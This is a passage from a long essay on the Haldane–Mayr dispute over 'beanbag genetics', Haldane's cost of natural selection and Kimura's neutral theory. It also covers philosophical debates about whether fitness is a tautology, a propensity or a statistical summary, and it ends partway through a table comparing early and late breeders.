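Haldane's next example was the balance between mutation and selection, which he had used to estimate human mutation rates. He imagined Mayr objecting that the two must obviously balance. They must in the long run, Haldane answered, "but how long is that?" Suppose the mutation rate is one in 100,000 and the allele is initially absent. If the allele causes a fatal disease in boys who inherit one copy on the X chromosome, it gets halfway to its equilibrium frequency in about two generations. If it is an ordinary recessive that kills anyone with two copies, this takes about 170 generations, or over four thousand years in humans. If two copies reduce fitness by only 1 per cent, it takes about 1,700 generations. The verbal argument is the same in all three cases, so no one could tell from it that an estimate is safe in the first case and unsafe in the others.

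Ewens finds this example unconvincing. He complains that Haldane gave no margins of error, did not show that the estimates agree with observation, and assumed a steady state although human populations have been changing. The first two complaints are reasonable. The third is a little unfair, since Haldane was warning against that assumption, and it matters least for the X-linked diseases he had started with.

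Haldane's best example may be one that Ewens passes over. Some babies with Rh-positive blood die because antibodies from an Rh-negative mother attack their blood cells. Let p be the frequency of the Rh-positive allele, D, and q that of the recessive Rh-negative allele, d. A baby is at risk only if its mother has two copies of d and its father supplies a D, which happens in a fraction pq² of births. All these babies have one copy of each allele. If a fraction k of them die,

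Δp = k·p·q²·(p − ½) / (1 − k·p·q²).

The change is zero when p = ½, but this equilibrium is unstable. If p is above ½ it rises further, and if it is below ½ it falls further, because each death removes one copy of each allele, which is a larger share of the rarer allele's copies. A distinguished colleague of Haldane's had calculated the equilibrium without noticing that it was unstable. Haldane inferred that Europeans, who carry many copies of both alleles, descend from a mixture of mostly Rh-positive and mostly Rh-negative peoples. Researchers later found populations in northern Spain and one Swiss canton in which d is the more common allele. These findings fit his idea but are weak evidence for it, since chance or some unknown advantage could also have made d common there.

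### Proving what everyone believes

Haldane also thought it worth "devoting some energy to proving the obvious". Suppose that type B is fitter than type A when B is rare and less fit when B is common, as with a mimic that deceives birds only while it is scarce. It seems obvious that the two types will settle into a stable mixture, but their proportions could instead overshoot and swing ever more widely, as happens in engineering when a regulator reacts too strongly. Haldane and his colleague Suresh Jayakar checked several biological cases and found no such danger.

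A simple model shows why. Let x be the frequency of B, and let B's fitness relative to A's be e^(c(½ − x)), so that the two are equally fit at x = ½. The mixture is stable if the constant c is below 8. If c is above 8, the frequency of B overshoots ½ by growing amounts. At c = 8, a very rare B organism would leave e⁴, or about 55, times as many offspring as an A organism. Few real advantages are nearly this large, so the verbal argument is right in practice, although it leaves out the limit on c.

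Ewens objects that stable mixtures of this kind, and those due to heterozygote advantage, need no serious mathematics. He would have chosen a harder case, with more than two alleles at a locus. The verbal rule that selection keeps all the alleles when heterozygotes are fittest works for two alleles but can fail for three. Suppose that the fitness of A₁A₂ is 1, that of A₁A₃ and A₂A₃ is 0.7, that of A₃A₃ is 0.6, and that of A₁A₁ and A₂A₂ is 0.5. Every heterozygote is fitter than every homozygote, yet A₃ disappears, because a population with equal numbers of A₁ and A₂ has a mean fitness of 0.75, while a rare A₃ allele nearly always occurs in heterozygotes with a fitness of 0.7.

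Haldane admitted that formal results can mislead too. Once a calculation has revealed one possible cause, biologists may assume it is the only one. Many assumed that heterozygote advantage preserved variation, because Fisher had proved in 1922 that it could. In 1963 Haldane and Jayakar showed that selection whose direction fluctuates can do the same. For instance, the fitness of recessives might alternate between 0.5 and 1.7 while that of dominants stays at 1. A rare recessive allele slowly gains because the arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 1.7 is 1.1. But when recessives are common, the dominant allele gains, because the number of recessives is multiplied by only 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85 over two generations. Haldane thought this explanation was correct less often than Fisher's, but suspected that biologists would have taken it for the usual one if he had published it first.

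### Scaffolding

Haldane compared mathematical theory to a scaffolding inside which biologists can build "a reasonably secure theory expressible in words". His example was Newton's theory of gravity. Newton had to show mathematically that planets attracted by the sun would keep to stable orbits rather than fall into it, as a sceptic might have said they would. But a teacher can now explain his theory without most of the details.

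The comparison helps explain why the results looked obvious to Mayr. He had learned them in words, from Dobzhansky and others, after the mathematicians had finished their work. It also implies that biologists can take the scaffolding down, but Haldane's evidence suggests this is risky. A 1962 genetics book claimed that the dark form of the peppered moth must originally have been recessive. If it had been, its spread would have taken thousands of years instead of fifty.

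Ewens thinks that Haldane "aimed too low" by defending small tactical results. Nobody can imagine Newton's mechanics without mathematics, he writes, whereas Darwin produced the grand sweep of evolutionary theory with none. A better defence would have rested on a few general principles that only mathematics could establish:

- Mendelian inheritance is not merely compatible with natural selection but necessary for it, because it preserves variation.
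- The additive genetic variance connects the genes to the resemblance between relatives and the response to selection.
- Chance does not destroy variation nearly as fast as the Hagedoorns had claimed.
- Selection can produce, in the time available, organisms that would be fantastically improbable without it.

To illustrate the last principle, suppose that an organ needs a particular allele at each of 100 loci, and each of these alleles has a frequency of 1 per cent. The chance that one set of 100 genes contains them all is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If selection raises every frequency to 99 per cent, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. This calculation is a much better reply to Mayr's question than the mutation rate of haemophilia. But it assumes that each allele is useful on its own before the others are common, and Mayr doubted that genes work this way.

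### What "average effect" means

Mayr's main objection was that a gene's value depends on which other genes are present. In a Web of Stories interview, he said that Fisher studied only additive effects, which he understood as a gene's direct effects on the organism, without its interactions with other genes. Weiss (2011), in *Review of "Haldane, Mayr, and Beanbag Genetics" by Krishna Dronamraju*, more cautiously calls the idea that evolution works one gene at a time an "alleged" view.

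An example with two loci shows what Fisher had in mind. For simplicity, let each organism have one copy of each gene:

| | With B | With b |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness with A | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Fitness with a | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Allele A helps its carriers if they have B and harms them if they have b. Let y be the frequency of B, and suppose that the alleles at the two loci combine at random. The average fitness of organisms with A is then 1.1y + 0.9(1 − y), and the average effect of having A instead of a is

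1.1y + 0.9(1 − y) − 1 = 0.2y − 0.1.

The average effect of A is +0.05 if three-quarters of the population has B, so A spreads, but −0.05 if only a quarter does, so A declines. This average includes the interaction because it is taken over all the backgrounds in which the allele occurs. It is also what one needs to calculate how A's frequency changes in the next generation.

Wright told Mayr in 1960 that showing that selection acts on the net effects of genes in their actual combinations "is not to ignore interaction". The philosopher Willem De Winter made a similar point in 1997. According to Rao and Nanjundiah, he thought that Mayr took the term "average effect" too literally and supposed that an allele with an average effect must have the same effect in every organism. Fisher also believed that over a species' long history recombination places each gene in practically every genetic background.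 That cannot be literally true, since 100 loci with two alleles each allow about 10³⁰ combinations, but an average needs only a representative sample of backgrounds.

Mayr later conceded much of this. He told Provine in 1986 that he had not studied the work of Fisher, Haldane or Wright carefully before attacking it, that he had wanted to provoke better science, and that he regretted calling Wright a beanbag geneticist. The geneticist James Crow concluded that Mayr had really been criticising textbook simplifications. Crow also defended simplified models because they often give the most useful insight into how populations change.

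Mayr was partly right, however. In the example, the average effect of A changes whenever the frequency of B does. Suppose A starts at 50 per cent and B at 25. B spreads, because it helps organisms that have A and makes no difference to the rest. A falls to about 42 per cent over a dozen generations, but by then most organisms have B, so A recovers and eventually spreads through the whole population. Anyone who measured A's fitness at the start and treated it as a constant would have predicted that A would disappear. Haldane's equations of 1924 did use constant fitnesses, sometimes over thousands of generations. In a letter of March 1961, Mayr correctly called this "an assumption we all know not to be realistic".

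They also disagreed about what "beanbag genetics" meant. In May 1963 Haldane wrote to Mayr about a model in which a slowly changing climate favours a new genotype, and selection on other genes that modify its effects makes the change sudden. Mayr wrote in the margin, "no longer bean-bag!" If the term covers only models without interaction between genes, much of Wright's and Haldane's work was not beanbag genetics.

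### The cost of natural selection

In one case Mayr's doubts about independent genes exposed a real weakness in Haldane's work. Haldane had asked in 1957 how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one allele with another. Suppose that organisms with the old allele have an extra risk s of dying before they breed, and let p be the frequency of the new one. In each generation a fraction s(1 − p) of the population dies for this reason, while p rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 1/p deaths for each unit of increase in p. Adding these up from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives a total of

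ln(1/p₀)

times the number of organisms in a generation. The strength of selection has cancelled out. Weak selection kills fewer organisms in each generation but takes longer, so the total is the same.

If the new allele starts at a frequency of one in a million, the cost is about 14 times the population. For organisms with two copies of each gene and no dominance, it is about 28, and Haldane took 30 as a typical figure. A species that can lose 10 per cent of each generation to this selection would therefore replace one allele every 300 generations. In his 1964 essay, Haldane suggested that this cost might be the main factor limiting the speed of evolution. Ewens points out that this suggestion is hard to reconcile with the peppered moth, in which Haldane had found selection far stronger than 10 per cent, although a species might exceed such a limit for fifty generations.

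The calculation assumes that each replacement needs its own deaths. Mayr questioned this in a letter of 2 January 1961. He wrote that if an organism dies because it has several bad genes, one death removes them all, and asked, "Wouldn't that change your calculations?" Haldane answered that he was still thinking about the cost of selection. In March he added that even a heavy loss may matter little if it comes early in life.

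An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose selection is replacing alleles at 1,000 loci at once in a population where each organism has one copy of each gene and every useful allele has reached 50 per cent. If deaths at each locus are independent, and organisms without the useful allele have an extra 5 per cent risk of dying, selection at each locus kills 2.5 per cent of the population. Suppose instead that organisms compete and the half with the fewest useful alleles dies. Before the deaths, the number of useful alleles per organism has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 16, so the survivors average about 13 more than the mean.

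| | Independent deaths at each locus | Death of the half with the fewest useful alleles |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in each useful allele per generation | 1.3 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |
| Share of the population that survives | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 2 |

Selection changes the genes equally fast in the two cases, but the first would wipe out any species. Biologists call the second kind *truncation selection*. Natural populations probably never have such a sharp cutoff, but selection may come fairly close when organisms compete for limited food or territory. Rao and Nanjundiah report that the cost of selection can be negligible in later models with truncation selection or interaction between loci.

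Ewens identifies the same fault in a different form. Geneticists had multiplied the fitnesses at all the loci to find the fitness of the best possible organism, and got absurdly large numbers. With a 1 per cent advantage at each of the 1,000 loci, an organism with every useful allele would have 143 times the average fitness. No such organism would ever exist, because the chance of one arising is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. An organism three standard deviations above the mean has about 547 useful alleles and only 1.6 times the average fitness.

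In 1968, before most biologists had recognised the problem, Kimura based an argument on Haldane's cost of selection. He estimated from the proteins of different mammals that a species replaces one unit of its DNA about every two years. By Haldane's calculation, selection could not replace DNA that fast in any mammal, so Kimura concluded that most of the changes must be *neutral*, with no effect on fitness, and must spread by chance. This became the *neutral theory* of molecular evolution. Rao and Nanjundiah call it arguably the most important contribution of population genetics since the evolutionary synthesis, and note that it rested on a less than firm foundation.

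The neutral theory outlived the argument from cost because biologists can test the theory's predictions without relying on that argument. Neutral changes should accumulate at the mutation rate whatever the population's size, so biologists can use them as a rough clock to date when species separated. Biologists now widely accept that chance accounts for most change in DNA that does not code for proteins, though they still dispute how much it contributes to the evolution of proteins.

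Haldane had written that if someone proved his account of the cost of selection false, the proof would "probably reveal the truth". This prediction was roughly right, though the truth was closer to what Mayr had suspected. Haldane's algebra was correct, but he had wrongly assumed that loci act independently. Mayr, a zoologist who distrusted equations, had noticed this fault by thinking about how animals die. But he could only ask whether interaction between loci would change the answer. It took further models to show that interaction could reduce the cost from an impossible level to a bearable one.

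### Interaction in organisms and in populations

Neither Mayr nor Haldane denied that genes interact constantly inside organisms. Haldane agreed that beanbag genetics does not explain how they interact, but replied that if it did, it would be the whole of biology rather than a branch of it. A geneticist who knows that one type of plant makes 10 per cent more seeds than another, but that 5 per cent fewer of them germinate, can calculate that the first type has a 4.5 per cent advantage without knowing the physiology behind either figure.

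Single-gene calculations can be useful for populations even when genes interact strongly inside organisms, although Mayr assumed they could not. Suppose that a plant makes a red pigment only if it has working enzymes at two steps, which depend on alleles A and B. This interaction is very strong, because neither allele has any effect without the other. Let each plant have one copy of each gene, let x and y be the frequencies of A and B, and count a red plant as 1 and a white one as 0. The variance in colour has an additive part, x(1 − x)y² + y(1 − y)x², and a part due to interaction, x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

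| Frequency of each working allele | Total variance | Additive share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.020 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.154 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.188 | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.010 | 18% | 82% |

When broken alleles are rare, nearly every plant that lacks A still has B, so losing A nearly always has the same effect. Interaction accounts for most of the variance only when both working alleles are rare, but then almost every plant is white and there is little variance of any kind. In 2008 William Hill, Michael Goddard and Peter Visscher argued more generally that most variable loci have one common allele and one rare one, so most of the genetic variance in complex traits should be additive even if the genes involved interact strongly. A large additive variance is therefore poor evidence that genes act independently, and finding strong interaction in the laboratory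 gives little reason to expect selection to fail.

An experiment that impressed Mayr illustrates both points. In 1949 Kenneth Mather and B. J. Harrison reported selecting fruit flies for the number of bristles on the abdomen. They could change the number considerably in either direction, as one would expect if much of the variance was additive. But selection also altered the flies' fertility and survival, which nobody had predicted. A breeder can use additive variance to forecast the selected trait well, but not the effects on other traits, and the forecast becomes less reliable as allele frequencies change.

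Ewens concedes that theories of many loci are still far from the account of the whole genome that Mayr wanted. He puts more hope in DNA sequences. When a useful mutation spreads quickly, it carries neighbouring stretches of its chromosome with it and leaves a region with unusually little variation. Biologists search for such regions, which may contain many loci, as signs of recent selection. The method is limited because the genes in a population share ancestors and so are not independent observations. Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 reduces the margin of error by 90 per cent in an ordinary survey, but for many genetic estimates it does so by only about 30 per cent, according to the formula Ewens gives.

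### The origin of species

Mayr's case was strongest on speciation, where the average effects of alleles are least useful. In his 1963 book he argued that a new species needs its own harmonious set of genes, and that a population can rebuild its gene pool in this way only in isolation. In Dobzhansky's two-locus account of hybrid sterility, the harmful combination of alleles does not occur until two populations interbreed, so the sterility can't be predicted from either allele's average effect before then.

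Haldane had no general mathematical theory of speciation, and his verbal suggestion of 1932 about small isolated groups was close to Mayr's view. In 1964 he criticised Mayr's reasoning about *sympatric speciation*, in which a species splits without a geographical barrier. Mayr had listed seven assumptions of a hypothetical case, including that an insect lives only on a certain plant and that it is badly adapted to a second plant. Haldane found these two almost contradictory, since an animal's fitness in a place where it never lives cannot affect its evolution. If Mayr had written that females lay eggs only on the first plant and that larvae do badly on the second, Haldane could have turned the case into equations.

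The criticism was fair, and it supports Haldane's claim that algebra forces people to state their assumptions exactly. Yet in the same passage he wrote that Mayr had convinced him that sympatric speciation was much rarer than some biologists believed. Mayr had done this by assembling evidence about where closely related species live, without using equations. Haldane planned to analyse the corrected version of the insect problem over the next few years, but died before he could.

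## Whether "survival of the fittest" is empty, and fitness as a propensity

Mayr and Haldane disagreed about how to calculate with fitness values, but both assumed that an organism's fitness helps to explain how many offspring it leaves. Some critics have denied even this. If a biologist says that dark moths left more offspring than pale ones because they were fitter, and by "fitter" she means that they left more offspring, she has explained nothing. Rosenberg and Bouchard, in *Matthen and Ariew's obituary for fitness*, state the general objection that if fitness means actual survival and reproduction, the principle of natural selection amounts only to the claim that organisms that survive and reproduce in larger numbers survive and reproduce in larger numbers. This is a *tautology*, a statement that is true whatever happens, so it cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another.

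### From Spencer to Popper

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. Wallace urged Darwin to adopt the phrase, and Darwin added it to later editions of the *Origin* as another name for natural selection. According to *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001), the word "fitness" then described an organism's vigour, or how well it suited its surroundings. It did not yet mean number of offspring.

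Biologists later widened the concept because selection acts on fertility as well as survival. If an organism has a probability p of reaching adulthood, and an adult of its kind has e offspring on average, its fitness is pe. A sterile organism that is certain to survive has a fitness of zero. The change made fitness more useful in equations, but brought the concept close to reproductive output, which it was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". This history may explain why the charge of tautology came so late. Evolving Thoughts' *The tautology problem* (2009) dates it to around the centenary of Darwin's theory, in the late 1950s.

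The best-known critic was Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be testable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. In 1974 he concluded that Darwinism was not a testable theory but a "metaphysical research programme", a framework in which scientists could look for testable theories. Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, emphasises that Popper did not mean this as an insult. He thought Darwinism far better than its rivals.

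Popper imagined that explorers found only three species of bacteria on Mars. A Darwinian could say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive, and could say the same if there were one species or none. The theory therefore does not predict that life will be varied. Popper accepted that it predicts gradual change, but some rival theories do too. He also thought that adaptation could explain a species' survival only if biologists could recognise adaptation by something other than survival, and he considered such a criterion very difficult to find.

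These criticisms concerned natural selection, not common descent, which Popper accepted. The NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, points out that the creationist Duane Gish ignored this distinction when he cited Popper in 1981. By then Popper had partly retracted the criticisms, writing in 1978, "I have changed my mind about the testability and logical status of the theory". He now thought that natural selection could be formulated as a testable theory, but that the testable version had exceptions.

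The NCSE treats this as an admission of error. Dolbeault thinks Popper conceded very little, because the exceptions Popper had in mind were traits produced by sexual selection. A narrow theory that excludes sexual selection is testable but false, and Popper still considered a broad theory that includes it hardly testable. Dolbeault seems right about what Popper believed. But even when a broad theory is hard to refute, its applications can be easy to test, and biologists mostly test those.

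### Replies to the charge

The NCSE gives the simplest reply, that "survival of the fittest" is a name for natural selection and not a definition of it. This is correct, but it does not help a biologist who defines fitness by reproduction.

A better reply is that biologists can often judge fitness from an organism's design before counting its offspring. Someone who knows how fast deer run can predict that long-legged wolves will do better than short-legged ones. When Nilsson shortened the nectar tubes of his orchids, he had reason to expect them to exchange less pollen, and the experiment could have proved him wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett generalised this idea by saying that the fitter of two organisms is the one that better solves the "design problems" its environment sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can list or count these problems. Overall design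 is also hard to measure. If long legs help a wolf to run but lose more heat in winter, a biologist needs a common unit to weigh the speed against the lost heat, and the obvious unit is the number of offspring.

The strongest reply is that even if the slogan is a tautology, the theory also depends on claims about which traits affect reproduction and how organisms inherit them, and these claims can be false. The equation p' = p·w_A/w̄ is true by arithmetic if w_A is the actual average number of offspring. But the claim that dark moths left more offspring because birds overlooked them on sooty bark could have been wrong, since Kettlewell might have found that birds ate both forms equally often. Nor does greater reproduction guarantee evolution, because the differences may not be heritable, as in Johannsen's pure lines.

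This answers the charge against biologists' explanations, but it doesn't settle what "fitter" means. The number of offspring an organism actually has is a poor measure of fitness, because an organism can have a useful trait and still die childless through bad luck.

### The twins and the lightning

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven described identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning while the other lives to have children. If fitness is the actual number of offspring, the survivor was fitter, even though the twins had the same traits.

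Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed the *propensity interpretation of fitness*, which instead treats fitness as a propensity, or disposition, to leave offspring with certain probabilities. A glass is fragile if it would probably break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, the twins could have been equally disposed to reproduce although only one did.

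To turn the disposition into a number, Brandon used the expected number of offspring. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the possible numbers of offspring, and P(Qᵢ) is the probability of each in a given environment, fitness is

A = Σ P(Qᵢ)·Qᵢ.

In Sober's example, an organism has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 of leaving 0, 1, 2 and 3 offspring, so its expected number is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.875. If both twins had these probabilities before the storm, they were equally fit, and the difference in their actual offspring was due to luck. If a trait such as poor eyesight had made one twin more likely to die, their fitnesses would have differed. The same distinction separates drift from selection when there are many organisms.

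Brandon could then state a principle of natural selection that is not a tautology in the original sense. If one organism is better adapted than another to their environment, it will *probably* leave more offspring, though it may not, just as a fair coin may land heads ten times in a row. But the principle is still close to a definition, since it amounts to little more than the claim that probable outcomes probably happen. Cooper reports in *Fitness and Explanation* that the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg denied that the propensity interpretation makes explanations by selection legitimate. Explaining an organism's offspring by its propensity to have offspring does sound like explaining why a glass broke by its fragility. Defenders answer that a disposition depends on underlying properties that scientists can investigate, such as the structure of the glass. They are right, but then most of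 the explanation comes from those properties, which was already the point of the previous reply to the charge.

The source of the probabilities is also unclear. If the physics of the storm determined where the lightning would strike, the dead twin never had a chance of reproducing. Brandon and Scott Carson suggested in 1996 that some of the randomness comes from quantum mechanics, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no independent evidence that quantum events cause most fitness differences. A biologist can avoid the question by averaging over organisms that share a trait. In *Fitness and the Twins*, Sober (2020) goes further and argues that evolutionary theory does not have to say whether the twins are equally fit, because it is fundamentally about the fitnesses of traits, not of individuals. Lightning that strikes regardless of eyesight does not make good eyesight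 less fit, whether or not the twins were equally fit.

### Why an expected number is not enough

In 1989 Beatty and Susan Finsen, who had earlier published as Susan Mills, criticised their own definition. Organisms with the same expected number of offspring can have different prospects, depending on how the possible numbers are spread out. The three asexual types below each average two offspring per organism over twelve generations. Within each generation, all members of a type have the same number.

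| Offspring per individual in twelve generations | Average | Variance | Descendants of one individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 1 in six generations, 3 in six | 2 | 1 | 729 |
| 1 in three generations, 2 in eight, 5 in one | 2 | 1 | 1,280 |

The second type does worse than the first because its numbers vary. The second and third have the same average and variance but differ in *skew*, which measures whether one tail of a distribution is longer than the other. Beatty and Finsen pointed out that skew can matter too.

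In 1990 Brandon subtracted a correction from the expected number of offspring, written f(E, σ²), where E is the environment and σ² is the variance in offspring number. He left f unspecified because biologists have to work it out for each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes the definition a template for indefinitely many definitions, since skew and other features also need corrections. Brandon accepted that his formula was only a schema. He treated the theory of natural selection as a guide to research rather than a set of general laws, much as Popper had.

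Sober found a problem that affects even the idea of a propensity. He imagined four cows standing in the corners of a large pasture. Two A cows have two calves each. Two C cows each toss a coin and have one calf or three. Each type can expect four calves in total, but A's expected *share* of the calves is

¼(4/6 + 4/8 + 4/8 + 4/10) = 52 per cent.

When both C cows have one calf, A's share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. When both have three, it falls only to 40 per cent, because A's four calves are part of a larger herd. With 200 cows of each type, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, and A's expected share is only 50.02 per cent. John Gillespie had shown in the 1970s that, for variation of this kind, fitness is approximately the average number of offspring minus σ²/N, where N is the population size.

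The difficulty is that N is not a property of the cow. Because the cows do not affect one another, adding more of them to a distant corner of the pasture does not change how any cow breeds, but it does change the fitness of the coin-tossing strategy. Sober concluded that in such cases fitness is not a propensity of the organism. His conclusion follows only if fitness has to predict a type's share of the population. If it only has to predict the expected number of calves, the ordinary average is enough.

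Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (2013), replied that such counterexamples refute the mathematical model but not the interpretation. They wanted a model that would also cover delayed effects. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves their number of offspring unchanged but makes them all sterile, and other species have mutations that cause sterility only dozens of generations later. Counting grandchildren would account for the first kind of mutation but not the second. Timing can also matter, because an organism that breeds earlier can be fitter than a later breeder with the same expected number of offspring.

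Their solution was to consider every possible future line of descendants. Let ω be one such line, Pr(ω) its probability and φ(ω, t) the number of descendants alive after t generations. Fitness is then

F = exp( lim (t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω)·ln φ(ω, t) dω ).

This is a long-run growth factor per generation. If an organism's descendants are certain to double in every generation, φ is 2^t, the expression inside the brackets is ln 2, and F is 2. An organism certain to have one offspring, with descendants like itself, has an F of 1. Suppose another organism and all its descendants each have an equal chance of leaving no offspring or two. They also average one offspring each, but their line has an 86 per cent chance of dying out within ten generations and is virtually certain to die out eventually. Pence and Ramsey's definition therefore gives this organism a lower fitness.

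The formula works only if the limit exists, which requires conditions such as non-chaotic population growth. It also needs a special rule for extinction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, it gives zero fitness to every organism with any chance of leaving no descendants. Averaging only over surviving lines would avoid this, but would remove the penalty for a high risk of extinction.

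A more general worry is that a definition based on the distant future cannot describe selection now. Brandon had made this objection to John Thoday, who in the 1950s defined fitness as the probability of having descendants after a very long time, such as a hundred million years. Brandon wrote that selection has no foresight. Sober answers that a long-term probability does not require foresight any more than a short-term one does. One baby may be more likely than another to reach 20 but less likely to reach 60, and these two facts don't contradict each other. He sees no need to choose one time scale for every purpose, whereas Pence and Ramsey want a single definition that applies everywhere.

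### Cause or summary

Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, argue that the fitness in population geneticists' equations does not cause evolution under any of these definitions. They distinguish *vernacular fitness*, an organism's overall competitive advantage, from *predictive fitness*, the expected rate at which a gene or trait will increase. They compare predictive fitness to the expected return on an investment, which estimates the growth that profits and dividends cause.

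Matthen and Ariew mainly criticise Sober's 1984 comparison of selection and drift to forces in Newtonian physics. Gravity and air resistance act separately on a falling ball, and a physicist can add them to find the total force. Matthen and Ariew deny that one can separate selection and drift in this way. If a fair coin lands heads four times in four tosses, no extra force of chance has acted on it. The same set-up explains both this result and the more likely result of two heads. Similarly, a useful new mutation may spread in one population and die out in another, even though its advantage and the risks it faces are the same in both.

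Matthen and Ariew reject attributing some individual deaths to selection and others to drift, because fitness concerns the probabilities for organisms of a given kind in general. In their example, one organism has better eyesight than its rival. One might attribute the rival's death to selection if it falls off a cliff because it cannot see the edge, and the keen-sighted organism's death to drift if lightning kills it. In a later paper, they call it incoherent to say that selection contributed 80 per cent to the history of the human eye and drift 20 per cent.

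Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew argued for a similar view in *The Trials of Life* (2002). On this *statisticalist* view, organisms live, breed and die for many particular reasons, and selection and drift are statistical descriptions of the results. Their opponents, the *causalists*, hold that selection itself causes populations to change.

Some causalists define selection without the word "fitness". Roberta Millstein defines it as a process in which physical differences between organisms are causally relevant to their reproductive success. Pence and Ramsey reply that this is too broad. Every mammal has a unique pattern of hair follicles, and hair can affect survival, but it doesn't follow that selection acts on every difference in the pattern. To say which differences matter, and how much, one needs a measure of fitness.

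Other causalists appeal to experiments. In 2005, Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber cited a study in which Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky started some fruit-fly populations with 20 founders and others with 4,000. The populations with 20 founders diverged more from one another. Reisman and Forber reasoned that if changing the amount of drift changes the outcome, then drift is a cause. A statisticalist can answer that the experimenters changed the number of flies, and that "drift" only describes what happened as a result.

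The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more practical argument for keeping a causal concept of fitness. Suppose biologists have estimated the fitnesses of two types as 7 to 3, but in the next generation the types leave equal numbers of offspring. Either the equal split was due to chance or the estimate was wrong. If the estimate were right and there were only ten offspring, the fitter type would still leave five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so they can conclude little from the result. Earlier censuses alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because chance may have distorted those too. Biologists also have to study what the organisms' traits do in their environment. Large samples reduce the problem, since an equal split among a hundred offspring would be very unlikely at 7 to 3, but even then only the traits would explain why the types differ.

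This is a good argument that biologists need something like vernacular fitness. It does not show that predictive fitness is a cause, and much of the dispute seems to come from using one word for both. Philosophers still have a substantive disagreement about whether a whole population can undergo a causal process called selection, or whether only the individual births and deaths are causes. Frank's 2026 point that the Price equation only describes change unless someone adds assumptions suggests that they won't settle it with algebra.

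### Why biologists could leave it unsettled

*Dogma and Doubt*, a Nature Institute essay critical of selection theory, explains biologists' lack of concern by arguing that critics question assumptions built into the field's language and so end up talking only to each other. But biologists did doubt selection when experiments seemed to count against it, as many did after Johannsen's work on pure lines.

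A more likely explanation is that working biologists rarely need a definition that covers every case. Kettlewell wanted to know whether birds ate more pale moths than dark ones, and the biologists who released the sticklebacks counted survivors. Each could choose a measure that suited the question, and Pence and Ramsey acknowledge that biologists do this routinely. The corrections are also often small in large populations, as in Sober's pasture. Causalists and statisticalists can use the same equations and expect the same allele frequencies.

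Sober thinks the correct definition still matters, because scientists want to understand what fitness is as well as to predict frequencies. Biologists sometimes also need a definition before they can measure fitness. For example, some termites live with a fungus they cultivate, and a biologist who wants to know whether one partnership is fitter than another must first decide whose offspring to count.

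## Measures of fitness that disagree with one another

A biologist who has decided whose offspring to count must also decide when to count them and over how many years. Different decisions give different numbers, and sometimes they rank the same organisms in opposite orders. Richard Dawkins, an Oxford biologist, tried to sort out the confusion in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), in a chapter that Oxford University Press' contents list for the book gives as "An Agony in Five Fits". He distinguished five main uses of "fitness":

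1. For Spencer, Wallace and Darwin, the fittest organisms were those whose bodies and habits best suited their way of life.
2. Population geneticists assign a fitness to a genotype, usually at a single locus.
3. Field biologists often mean the number of offspring that one individual raises in its lifetime. Dawkins called this classical fitness.
4. Inclusive fitness also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives.
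5. Personal fitness counts only the individual's own offspring, but includes those it owes to help from relatives.

The oldest sense of fitness can contradict all the others. Iseda, in *Changes in the concept of "fitness" in evolutionary biology*, describes how Francis Galton came to believe natural selection no longer operated in human society, because he thought physically and mentally inferior people were having the most children. Those people would have been the fittest by any count of offspring, but Galton judged fitness by qualities he admired. Haldane objected in 1938 that fitness in the Darwinian sense meant the average number of offspring left. Dobzhansky mostly avoided the word in his 1937 book, preferring "adaptive value".

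Counting offspring removes Galton's prejudices from the definition, but there are several ways to count.

### Early offspring or more offspring

Suppose one type of asexual organism has two offspring at age one and then dies, while another type has three at age two and then dies. The late breeder has more offspring in its lifetime. But if all the young survive, the early breeder's line doubles every year, while the late breeder's triples every two years, a factor of √3, or about 1.73, per year. After twelve years, one early breeder has 4,096 living descendants and one late breeder has 729.

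In general, let l_x be the chance of surviving to age x and m_x the number of offspring an organism has at that age. Its expected lifetime total is

R₀ = Σ l_x·m_x,

while its line's growth rate, r, is the solution of

Σ e^(−rx)·l_x·m_x = 1.

The factor e^(−rx) makes later offspring count for less when a line is growing. Fisher called r the *Malthusian parameter*. Here r is ln 2, or 0.69, for the early breeder and ½ ln 3, or 0.55, for the late one.

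No population can double every year for long, and the better measure depends on how crowding stops the growth. Suppose that crowding kills only newborns. If early breeders fill the habitat, half the newborns must die to keep the population steady. A rare late breeder then has 1.5 surviving offspring every two years, so its line grows by a factor of √1.5, or 1.22, per year. If late breeders fill the habitat, two newborns in three die, and an early breeder's line shrinks. Now suppose that crowding instead kills the same fraction of every age group each year. Late breeders must survive it twice before they reproduce, and the result is reversed:

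| Who dies from crowding | Yearly growth of a few early breeders among late ones | Yearly growth of a few late breeders among early ones | Type that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
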